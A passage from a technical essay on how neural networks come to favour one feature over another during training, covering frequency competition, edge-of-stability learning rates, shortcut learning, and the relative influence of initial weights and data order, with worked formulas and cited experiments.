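$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -p\left(4\beta + \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D.$$

When $D$ is small, both magnitudes grow, and larger magnitudes grow faster. When $D$ is more than 90°, the magnitudes shrink until the phases have turned far enough towards each other. The frequencies within a neuron do not affect one another at this stage, so each has its own deadline, as in the three-layer race.

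He and colleagues prove that if all the frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment wins. Their simulations show that a larger magnitude also helps. By the equations above, the extra magnitude needed to offset a misalignment rises steeply as the misalignment grows. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start equal, a frequency that is 45° out of alignment needs a magnitude about 5% larger to tie with a perfectly aligned one. At 90° it needs about 21%, and at 135° about 65%.

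If each of the 512 neurons learned one of the 11 frequencies independently and with equal probability, the chance that any frequency would be missing would be less than one in $10^{20}$. Each frequency would get about 47 neurons, give or take 7. With a hundred times as many neurons, the relative variation would fall from 14% to 1.4%. The layer's mixture of frequencies would be nearly the same for every seed, even though we could hardly predict what any one neuron will learn without examining its initial weights.

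The type of neuron also matters. In the ReLU network, the trained neurons had similar magnitudes, so none dominated the output. He and colleagues report that neurons that square their input often train unstably, because a few with well-aligned phases grow much faster and dominate the output. This fits the two laws, since a squaring neuron has three factors and a ReLU neuron has two. However, the ReLU experiment used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight and so tends to even out growth, which makes the comparison less clean.

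Covering every frequency also improves the answer. Each frequency adds errors, which cancel when many neurons contribute. In networks that He and colleagues built by hand from 128 neurons, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and below $10^{-14}$ with all 11. So frequencies are less redundant than language and code were in the Spanish-code example.

### When the neurons share an embedding

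*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied the same task in a network with a different structure, which first converts each number into an embedding, a list of trainable values that all later neurons share as input. Only three to five frequencies survived training, although 29 are possible with the modulus of 59 used in some experiments.

The starting embedding largely determined which frequencies survived. Ding and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of 10 starting embeddings, varying the other random choices. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. A frequency survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. A simple classifier that used each frequency's initial strength and early rate of change predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy.

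A frequency's initial strength in the embedding is a sum over all its dimensions, so the average law applies. With normally distributed starting values, the relative spread in strength is $1/\sqrt{d}$ in an embedding of $d$ dimensions, or about 9% at their usual setting of 128. The starting strengths were therefore quite similar, but competition enlarged the differences until most frequencies had disappeared. More frequencies survived in larger embeddings, so widening moved the network towards a mixture, though a far less complete one than in He and colleagues' experiment.

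The shared embedding may not be the only cause. Ding and colleagues also used strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking any frequency that training does not maintain. And a network needed about three frequencies to bring the loss close to zero, so a single frequency was never a good solution.

### When width replaces the gamble with a mixture

If neurons choose independently and end up with similar influence, a wide layer gives each feature a predictable share. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derives a formula for that share in a race where, as with three factors, growth accelerates with size. If feature $i$ has signal strength $\mu_i$, and the initial weights follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution with exponent $b$, a neuron adopts it with probability

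$$\frac{\mu_i^b}{\sum_j \mu_j^b}.$$

Take two features and $b = 3$. A feature with a 10% advantage wins 57% of neurons, and it would need a 167% advantage to win 95% of them. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, that 57% share has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, and an advantage of about 1.1% is enough to win a majority of neurons on 95% of seeds. But the majority is narrow. Even when the advantage is 10%, the losing feature still has 43% of the neurons, which will counteract the winner's neurons on conflict cases.

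Later training can make such a mixture more even. Tian proves that in tasks like modular addition, once the layer has learned some of the features, the gradient pushes the remaining neurons towards the missing ones. This requires that learning the missing features would reduce the loss further, so it doesn't apply to a fully redundant feature once the other feature fits the labels.

Greater width reduces dependence on the seed much less when a few fast-growing neurons can fit the labels before the rest have moved, or when all the neurons depend on the same small component. It also helps less when the layer's overall lead grows during training, as in the pitchfork equation. A lead that starts near $1/\sqrt{m}$ and grows at rate $r$ becomes large after a time of about $\ln(m)/(2r)$. That is $4.6/r$ for 10,000 neurons and $6.9/r$ for a million, so a hundredfold increase in width makes this time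 only 50% longer. The decisive advantage still falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so near-ties are rarer in wide networks. When a near-tie does occur, the network can still adopt different features on different seeds if training runs long enough.

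## Does a larger learning rate strengthen the winner or undo it?

The equations for the race between chains of weights assume infinitely small training steps. Real steps have a finite length, equal to the learning rate, $\eta$, times the size of the gradient. Small steps preserve the outcome of the race, but steps large enough to make the loss oscillate can return part of the prediction to the losing chain.

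### Sharpness and the edge of stability

Suppose that along one direction the loss is $\frac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. The slope is $\lambda\theta$, so one step changes $\theta$ to

$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta.$$

If the curvature is $\lambda = 20$ and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.09$, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it, because the displacement is multiplied by $-0.8$. If $\eta = 0.11$, the factor is $-1.2$ and the weights move further away with each step. They stop converging once $\eta\lambda$ reaches 2. A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and its sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. Training can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is no greater than $2/\eta$.

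Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that real networks reach this limit without diverging. When they used the whole training set at every step, the sharpness rose to $2/\eta$, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss moved up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes $2/\eta$ as a universal threshold for this kind of training. Cohen and colleagues expect something similar when each step uses a small batch, though not centred on the sharpness.

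### Why a shared solution is flatter

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applies this limit to linear networks with $H$ parallel pathways of $L$ layers each. The pathways receive the same input, and their outputs must add up to a target of strength $s$. With tiny steps and more than two layers, a small initial lead lets one pathway take over, as in the earlier race.

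Under squared error, the sharpness at a perfect fit is the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to every weight. If a pathway contributes $\sigma_h$ and its layers are balanced, each of its weights is $\sigma_h^{1/L}$, and the output's slope with respect to each is $\sigma_h^{(L-1)/L}$. Adding the squares gives

$$\lambda = L\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sigma_h^{\,2-2/L}.$$

In a network with $L$ layers, a single pathway that carries the whole target has sharpness $L\,s^{2-2/L}$. Splitting the target evenly across $H$ pathways multiplies this by $H^{2/L-1}$. For two pathways, the factor is 1 with two layers, 0.79 with three and 0.54 with twenty. A large learning rate therefore favors neither arrangement in a two-layer network, but it can rule out the one-pathway solution in a deeper one.

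Kim and Lee trained a network with $L = 20$, $H = 2$ and $s = 1$. The one-pathway solution has sharpness 20, so it is stable only for learning rates below $2/20 = 0.1$. The even split has sharpness 10.7 and is stable up to about 0.187. For learning rates between these limits, training should stop shifting signal between the pathways once the sharpness falls to $2/\eta$, which gives the following splits.

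| Learning rate | Largest stable sharpness | Split between the pathways |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | above 20 | about 100 to 0 |
| 0.12 | 16.7 | 90 to 10 |
| 0.15 | 13.3 | 77 to 23 |
| 0.18 | 11.1 | 60 to 40 |
| 0.187 | 10.7 | 50 to 50 |

Early in large-step training, while the weights were small, the loss was flat enough for the usual race between pathways, and one pulled ahead. As that pathway approached the full target, the sharpness passed $2/\eta$, the error began to oscillate, and signal moved to the other pathway.

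A three-layer network shows why the oscillation moves signal in that direction. With tiny steps, the difference between $1/w_1$ and $1/w_2$ stays constant. A finite step multiplies a weight by $1+\eta r w$, where $r$ is the residual, and so changes its reciprocal to

$$\frac1w-\eta r+\frac{\eta^2r^2w}{1+\eta r w}.$$

The middle term is the same for both pathways, so it cancels from the difference. The last term is positive whether the output is too high or too low, as long as the step does not reverse the weight's sign. It is larger for the larger weight, so every step narrows the gap between the reciprocals. With small steps the residual vanishes before the gap narrows much, but at the edge of stability the residual persists and the small corrections add up.

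The learning rate also has an upper limit, because a very large step can push the leading pathway's weights past zero. Kim and Lee define a threshold below which a lone pathway always recovers from an overshoot. The ratio of this threshold to the ordinary limit of $2/\lambda$ grows roughly as the logarithm of depth. In the twenty-layer example, the threshold is about 0.29, which leaves room for complete rebalancing.

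They also tested a nonlinear network with two three-layer pathways and the tanh activation, which flattens large positive and negative values. At a learning rate of about half the stability limit, one pathway took over. At the rate calculated for the even split, the pathways ended up contributing nearly equally. Nonlinear networks usually needed slightly higher rates than linear ones to balance fully.

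### From pathways to features

Two features that agree on every training example are mathematically the same as two pathways, because only the sum of their contributions affects the loss. If their signals are equally strong, rebalancing shrinks the winner's lead without reversing it, so the seed still determines which feature contributes more. But the two contributions nearly cancel when the features disagree, so the network may follow neither.

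We can extend the formula to unequal signals. If feature $h$ has signal strength $c_h$, the sharpness becomes

$$L\sum_h c_h^{2/L}\,\sigma_h^{\,2-2/L},$$

and for $L$ above 2 the flattest solution gives each feature a share proportional to $c_h^{-2/(L-2)}$. With three layers, a feature with a 10% stronger signal supplies only about 45% of the prediction there. A stronger signal helps a feature grow early in the race, but it also makes the loss curve more steeply around a solution that relies on that feature. Large steps can therefore cancel an advantage in availability.

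A larger learning rate does not erase every advantage. When Kim and Lee gave the pathways different depths, the shallower one learned faster and took over with a small learning rate, while a large one moved some of the signal to the deeper pathway. By their formula, the flattest split between a three-layer and a seven-layer pathway still leaves about 80% with the shallower one.

The equivalence fails if the features sometimes disagree in training, because moving signal to the less accurate feature then increases the error. Kim and Lee's theorem does not cover this case, and their experiments compare pathways rather than natural features such as colour or shape.

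*Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting closer to a contest between features. The network has one trained layer, whose neurons square positive inputs. Every example contains a weak feature, and most also contain a strong one. The paper proves that small steps leave the response to the weak feature at roughly its initial size, while large, oscillating steps make it grow substantially. One version of the proof uses a single training example that contains both features, so neither examples lacking the strong feature nor random batches can explain the result.

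Suppose the output alternates between too low and too high, and the response to the strong feature rises by 25% and then falls by 20%, returning to where it started because $1.25\times0.8=1$. The response to a weak feature learned a tenth as fast rises by 2.5% and falls by 2%, a net gain of 0.45%. After a thousand cycles, it is about 90 times as large. Lu and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small simulation with learning rates of 0.1 and 1.2. However, their theorem assumes that the output keeps oscillating by at least a fixed amount, which happens only for some learning rates.

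Results for two-layer linear networks are less uniform. In *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) used 20 examples with 30 inputs, only three of which mattered. When each step used all the examples, larger steps made it harder to find the solution that relied on those three inputs. Large steps had the same effect as shrinking the starting weights of the inputs with the largest gradients, which biased training against solutions that relied on them. In *Mind the Drift*, Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) identify a second effect, which builds up while the gradients keep the same sign and largely cancels out once the signs alternate. It can reinforce or outweigh the first effect, so large steps sometimes still recover the solution with few inputs.

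### Do large steps favour shortcuts?

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, summarised the evidence at the time as showing that large learning rates favour simple patterns shared by many examples, while small rates help networks learn complex patterns and memorise. That would suggest a larger learning rate strengthens whichever feature is more available.

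In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) tested networks on data with 16 features, each sufficient to classify every example. They trained 50 networks at each learning rate and measured accuracy on inputs with only one informative feature. At small rates, accuracy was similar for all 16. Just above the highest rate at which training still converged, one feature became much more important than the others, and it remained so after further training at a small rate. At still higher rates, the networks learned all the features poorly.

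Sadrtdinov and colleagues found a similar specialisation in photographs, where they separated coarse patterns from medium and fine detail. Networks trained at moderately large learning rates relied mainly on medium detail, which generalises well, while those trained at small rates slightly preferred coarse patterns. The larger rates therefore did not simply favour the easiest feature. The researchers caution that the results could differ when a feature that is useful in training is misleading on other data.

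Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Each training set had a shortcut that usually matched the label and a harder feature that always did. In their coloured-digit task, colour matched the digit in 97.5% of training images. In another task, each image showed a bright digit beside a dim one, and the dim digit determined the label. They trained most networks to 100% training accuracy, with at least three seeds per setting, then tested them on images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. For celebrity photographs, they reported accuracy on the group where the network did worst.

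| Task and network | Learning rates tried | Lowest and highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7%, 76.1% |
| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3%, 91.5% |
| Coloured digits, ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7%, 86.4% |
| Bright and dim digits, ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0%, 95.7% |
| Celebrity photographs, Swin Transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9%, 48.2% |

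Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The gains were largest in the deeper image classifiers and small in the fully connected network.

The proposed explanation is that a network usually learns colour first, and large steps quickly make its predictions very confident, even on the exceptions, where colour points to the wrong class. In a two-class version of the task, these images supply about 16% of the total gradient when colour contributes log-odds of 2, but 79% when it contributes 5. Their gradient then pushes the network away from colour and towards shape. With small steps this push is weaker, so the network can keep using colour and memorise the exceptions. Across several tasks, test accuracy correlated strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the training loss.

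### How much of the conflict is real?

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "sparse". Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that large steps, together with batch noise, leave fewer internal features active for any given input. A network can have few active neurons and still respond to the right property of the image. Barsbey and colleagues found that large learning rates produced both sparser activity and less reliance on shortcuts. But some rates improved test accuracy while being too low to make activity sparser, so sparsity is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

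Another part of the explanation is that the 16-feature task, unlike Barsbey and colleagues' tasks, had no exceptions in its training data, so a network could specialise in any feature without making errors.

The results for features that always agree are harder to reconcile. Kim and Lee found that larger steps spread the prediction across pathways, but Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that they concentrated it on fewer features. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Kim and Lee's weights started tiny, so small steps produced a clear winner that large steps could undo. Sadrtdinov and colleagues held the overall size of the weights fixed and used random batches, and their networks had no clear winner when trained with small steps. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) found that in ordinary image classifiers, the final sharpness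 falls and the weights grow once the learning rate passes a critical value. This supports the idea that large steps select flatter solutions, but the researchers did not measure which features those solutions used.

Barsbey and colleagues' results give no reason to expect a larger learning rate to switch the model from language to code, because the Spanish-code training set has no exceptions for large steps to amplify. Rebalancing could still weaken the model's preference for language if fine-tuning reached the edge of stability and the pretrained weights left room for signal to move.

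## Which matters more, the initial weights or the order of the data?

So far, the win-probability formula has assumed that the seed sets a random starting point and the lead then grows smoothly. But training is also random at every step, because each batch contains only a few examples and so shifts the lead by a slightly different amount. Reordering the data changes the sequence of these shifts. In the simplest model, one formula can include both kinds of randomness, and which matters more depends on the learning rate, the batch size and how quickly a lead grows.

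### Adding noise to the growing lead

While the lead is small, the pitchfork equation with noise is

$$dx = (h + rx)\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\,dW,$$

where $dW$ stands for a stream of independent random pushes and $D$ sets their strength. Multiplying the lead by $e^{-rt}$ removes the growth and leaves

$$x(t)\,e^{-rt} = x_0 + h\int_0^t e^{-ru}\,du + \sqrt{2D}\int_0^t e^{-ru}\,dW_u.$$

Both sides have the same sign as the lead, so feature A wins if the right side ends up positive. The first term is the starting lead, and the second approaches $h/r$. The third adds up the random pushes, with early ones counting for more because they have longer to grow. Its variance approaches

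$$2D\int_0^\infty e^{-2ru}\,du = \frac{D}{r}.$$

If the starting lead has standard deviation $s$ across seeds and is independent of the noise, the two variances add, and

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h/r}{\sqrt{s^2 + D/r}}\right).$$

Without noise, this reduces to the earlier formula. The initial weights matter more than the order of the data when $s^2$ is larger than $D/r$. Faster growth increases their relative influence because noise has less time to build up. In Kondepudi and Prigogine's slow sweep, the starting lead dies out before growth begins, so $s$ has no effect.

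To find $D$, suppose that the push from a single example varies with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/B$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$ to the variance of the lead. If we measure time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, one unit of time contains $1/\eta$ steps. The variance therefore grows by $\eta\sigma^2/B$ per unit of time, which gives

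$$D = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

Doubling the batch size thus has the same effect on $D$ as halving the learning rate. The table compares two settings with $r = 1$, $h = 0.1$, $s = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 1$.

| | Small steps, large batches | Large steps, small batches |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate $\eta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Batch size $B$ | 100 | 5 |
| Variance from initial weights, $s^2$ | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
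| Variance from batches, $D/r$ | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Share due to initial weights | 98% | 20% |
| Win probability of feature A | 97.6% | 81.4% |
| $h$ needed to win on 95% of seeds | 0.083 | 0.184 |

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, adds to $D$ in the same way as batch noise, and so does random cropping of images. The choice of which examples to collect instead shifts $h$ for the whole run. With $n$ training examples, this adds about $\sigma^2/(nr^2)$ to the variance, or 0.001 for 1,000 examples in the settings above.

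The expression for $D$ assumes that batches are independent. Most training programs shuffle the data and use every example once per pass, so the random pushes nearly cancel over a full pass if the weights change little during it. When a contest lasts several passes, the order of the data should therefore matter less than the formula suggests.

### Varying one source at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied one source of randomness at a time, holding the others fixed, and made 100 runs for each. The sources were the initial weights, the data order, random changes to the images, and cuDNN, a software library whose results can differ very slightly between identical calculations. The standard deviation of test accuracy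 was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points whichever source they varied, and 0.26 when they varied all of them at once. In every condition, two networks disagreed on about 10.6% of the test images.

They then changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the two networks' accuracy differed by 10 percentage points after three passes through the data, although both finished near 90%. Over 100 runs with such one-bit changes, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. In a linear model, one-bit changes did not alter any test predictions.

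Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated this sensitivity by training pairs of identical networks on exactly the same batches after perturbing one of the two. They then measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. Perturbing a single weight near the start of training reliably produced a large rise, but the effect shrank quickly when they perturbed the network later. Matching up the neurons of the two networks did not remove the rise, so the networks had probably learned different functions.

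Larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made the pairs diverge less. Both networks in a pair saw the same batches, so $D$ cannot explain the smaller divergence. These settings must also change how strongly training amplifies an existing difference.

A single growing lead does not explain these results. In the pitchfork, a change of $5\times10^{-10}$ could alter the winner only if the run started almost exactly on the tipping point. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the two sets of weights did not grow exponentially, as it would under a linear instability. Small differences can grow in many other directions in a network, and most of these may be unrelated to which of two features it adopts.

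Two later studies separated the sources in other kinds of model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model, with five runs per condition. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studied an image generator whose training adds random noise to the images at every step, and scored it by how closely its output resembled real images. The next table shows the variance when only one source changes, as a percentage of the variance when all of them change.

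| Study | Initial weights | Data order | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | 78% | 92% | image changes 78%, cuDNN 72% |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 86% | 77% | none |
| *The FID Lottery* | 45% | 25% | training noise 59%, hardware 1% |

The rows total between 130% and 320%, whereas each would total about 100% if the sources added together as they do in the formula. This is probably because training amplifies almost any difference until the runs are about as far apart as they will get, so a second source adds little. The differences within a row are mostly too small to establish a ranking, because with five runs, for instance, an estimated standard deviation is typically wrong by about a third.

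Rounding differences do not always grow this much. In *The FID Lottery*, the scores of 24 runs with identical seeds on several graphics processors varied less than repeated scores of a single trained model.

Earlier studies also disagreed about whether initial weights or data order matters more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites one study that found data order less important and another that found the reverse. The first used a learning rate below the best value, and the formula predicts its result because a small $\eta$ makes $D$ small.

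### Crossing the two seeds

In the formula, a favourable initialization adds the same amount to the lead under every data order. If the features are exactly tied and initialization and data order each supply half of the variance, two runs that share one of the two seeds should have the same winner two-thirds of the time. Researchers can test whether the effects of the seeds add in this way by training every combination of several initializations and several data orders.

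In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large, a pretrained model with 340 million parameters, in which only the 2,048 weights of a new output layer were random. They tried every combination of 25 sets of output weights and 25 data orders on each of three small language tasks, and of 15 sets and 15 orders on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in all.

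The two seeds had effects of similar size, but neither explained much alone. On a paraphrase recognition task, fixing the output weights reduced the variance in validation scores by about 10%, and fixing the data order reduced it by about 6%. On a grammar task, the reductions were about 21% and 12%. These figures probably overstate the effects slightly, because they are based on average standard deviations rather than average variances. On all three small tasks, roughly two-thirds or more of the variance came from the particular combination of seeds or from randomness that neither seed controlled. On the larger task, classifying film reviews, fixing the data order removed about a quarter of the variance and fixing the output weights removed almost none.

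Dodge and colleagues also report that the best and worst seeds differed significantly on every task. However, comparing the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would typically produce a p-value near 0.01 by chance, and several of their p-values are close to that. The more convincing evidence is that one set of output weights ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. Much of the variation on the small tasks came from runs that failed to learn and scored about as well as always guessing the most common label.

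The dependence on the combination was even stronger in a synthetic experiment. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other relations among 5,175 cities, without ever showing them the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test examples mixed the two groups. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%.

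Yang and Park took ten runs and paired each run's initial weights with each run's data order. Neither the initial weights nor the data order from a good run did better than the others once the two were separated. The effect of a batch depends on the network's current weights, so a data order that helps one initialization may do nothing for another.

### When accuracy hides the choice of feature

Most of these experiments measured accuracy or loss, and Jordan argues that much of the variation in test accuracy is harmless. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. In the longest runs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. But the runs that scored best on one half of the test images did hardly any better than average on the other half.

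He explains that each image behaves like a separate biased coin. Across seeds, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Independent coins for all 10,000 test images would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Subtracting that variance from the observed variance leaves a true standard deviation of only 0.033 points, so about 95% of the observed variance comes from having a finite set of test images.

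This result limits how much a contest between features could affect ordinary accuracy. Suppose seeds split evenly between two features, one right on every conflict case and the other always wrong on them. If conflict cases make up a share $q$ of the data, the true accuracy has a standard deviation of $q/2$. Given Jordan's estimate, $q$ can be at most about 0.07%, or 7 images in 10,000. On a test of only conflict cases, the same split would give a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and more test images would not reduce it. A larger split can also go undetected in ordinary accuracy if each feature leads to equally many errors on different images, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem.

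Jordan found that his conclusion did not hold when the test data differed from the training data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the true standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. His conclusion also did not hold when fine-tuning was unstable. When he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each, the true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger.

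*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) comes closest to separating the effects of initialization and data order on conflict cases. It combined three data orders with five initializations and found that neither affected accuracy on data like the training set. On data from a different distribution, both changed accuracy, with similar ranges.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained 25 copies of the smaller BERT model, varying the initial weights and data order together, and fine-tuned each copy five times. One task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. They also tested the models on sentence pairs where a common shortcut, such as checking whether the sentences share words, gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of test on a hundred BERT runs.

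| Test | Disagreement, same pretrained copy | Disagreement, different pretrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Pairs on which the shortcut fails | 11.7% | 18.1% |

Models disagreed almost twice as often when the shortcut failed as when it worked. In both cases, changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about two-thirds as much disagreement as changing both the seed and the pretrained copy. Accuracy on the harder pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds.

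van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two of the largest models whose loss spiked during training. The individual answers agreed less well. On two sets of science questions, agreement reached only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are ordinary questions, so the disagreement does not show that the models rely on different features.

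Each seed in *PolyPythias* changed both the initial weights and the data order, so we cannot divide the variance between them, except in some 160-million-parameter versions that vary the two separately. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these versions to track how much different kinds of text contributed at each stage of training. The overall pattern was similar for all the seeds, but data order produced slightly more variation than initial weights did.

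### What is random in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs usually share their starting weights, so the lead starts at the same value $m$ in every run. The win probability becomes

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m + h/r}{\sqrt{D/r}}\right).$$

With $m = -0.2$, $h = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, feature A wins about 16% of runs when $D = 0.01$ and essentially none when $D = 0.00005$. Repeated fine-tuning runs could therefore all give the same winner, even if a model pretrained from another seed would have adopted the other feature.

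A new output layer brings back some initial randomness, as in Dodge and colleagues' experiment. LoRA adapters have a smaller effect at the start because they leave the model's output unchanged until training begins. Their random starting values can still change how quickly training strengthens each feature, so $h$ or $r$ in the formula may differ slightly between seeds.

Sharing the starting weights usually makes runs more alike, but more pretraining doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks tolerated much larger perturbations than randomly initialized ones. Longer pretraining increased this tolerance in image classifiers but reduced it on some language tasks, for both BERT and OLMo.

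Three studies compare the influence of pretraining with that of the fine-tuning seed. In one, Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They froze 25 pretrained models and trained five small classifiers on top of each. Accuracy stayed near 62.6%, but the correlation between the models' choices and the real share of women and men in each occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The average correlation over each pretrained model's five classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretrained models, compared with 0.05 if the pretrained model made no difference. The variance was thus nearly five times as large, close to the ratio of five that would result if the pretrained model explained everything. Those figures are rounded, however, and when the researchers trained 25 more classifiers on each of five pretrained models, four of the five looked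 more alike than before.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. The fine-tuning seed affected the biases somewhat, and slightly more than it affected factual knowledge. But the patterns of bias grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction dataset. Because OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, this result shows that the choice of model matters, but not how much the pretraining seed does.

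Yang and Park varied the pretraining seed itself. They fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with 14 data orders each, and accuracy on the mixed examples usually varied much less between data orders than between pretraining seeds. Copying a good model's internal representation into a poor model raised the poor model's accuracy to about 28%, but training the poor model to match the good model's outputs did not help. The data order made a large difference only for models near the boundary between success and failure, as the formula predicts when $m + h/r$ is close to zero.

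## When during training does the choice become fixed?

A new data order can change which feature the network adopts while one feature is only slightly ahead, but not once it is far ahead. We can call the choice fixed at time $t$ if, from then on, neither a small change to the weights nor a new order for the remaining data would change which feature the network adopts.

In the noisy pitchfork, the rest of training is like a fine-tuning run that starts from the current lead, so the win-probability formula for fine-tuning applies. The choice is therefore fixed at the 95% level once the lead is more than $1.645\sqrt{D/r}$ from the tipping point at $-h/r$. With $r = 1$, that distance is about 0.012 for the small steps and large batches compared earlier, and 0.16 for the large steps and small batches. The final lead is about 1, so the choice can be fixed while the lead is still a small fraction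 of its final size. If $h = 0$ and we measure the lead in log-odds, a lead of 0.012 moves the probability on a conflict case from 50% to 50.3%, which few tests would detect.

When the choice becomes fixed, the network can still favour the feature it will not end up adopting. If A has an advantage of $h = 0.1$, the tipping point is a lead of $-0.1$. A network with a lead of $-0.05$ slightly favours B, but with small steps and large batches it goes on to adopt A under almost every data order.

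### Alignment before the loss falls

The three-layer race has a similar delay. With starting weights of 0.011 and 0.010, the leading feature supplies 94% of the output after 85 units of time. But the output is then only about 0.5% of its target, and the squared error has fallen by about 1%, which would barely show on a plot of the loss.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this kind of hidden progress silent alignment. In their two-layer linear model, the weights turn towards the input direction that predicts the label within a time of about $1/s$, where $s$ is the strength of the target. The loss starts to fall noticeably only after about

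$$\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the initial weights. If $s = 1$, this is 4.6 times the alignment time for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 13.8 times for $\sigma = 0.001$. Smaller starting weights lengthen the silent period without delaying the alignment. In deeper networks they delay both, but alignment can still finish first.

Atanasov and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its kernel had aligned with the labels by about time 50, but the loss did not begin to fall until around time 300. The kernel of a larger image classifier also aligned before it grew. In both experiments, the researchers had transformed the images so that they varied equally in every direction. Without this step, the kernel has to keep changing direction while the loss falls, so less of the alignment happens beforehand.

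In silent alignment, a network organises its features before its loss changes, but it doesn't always select one feature over another. If two features always agree, the direction that predicts the label is a fixed mixture of both, and a fully connected two-layer linear network aligns with that mixture on every seed. For one feature to exclude the other, something must also amplify its lead, as depth does in the three-layer race.

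### Temporary deficits

Biologists use the term critical period for a stage early in life when a temporary loss of sensory input causes permanent harm. Covering one of a kitten's eyes during this stage, for example, can permanently damage its vision in that eye.

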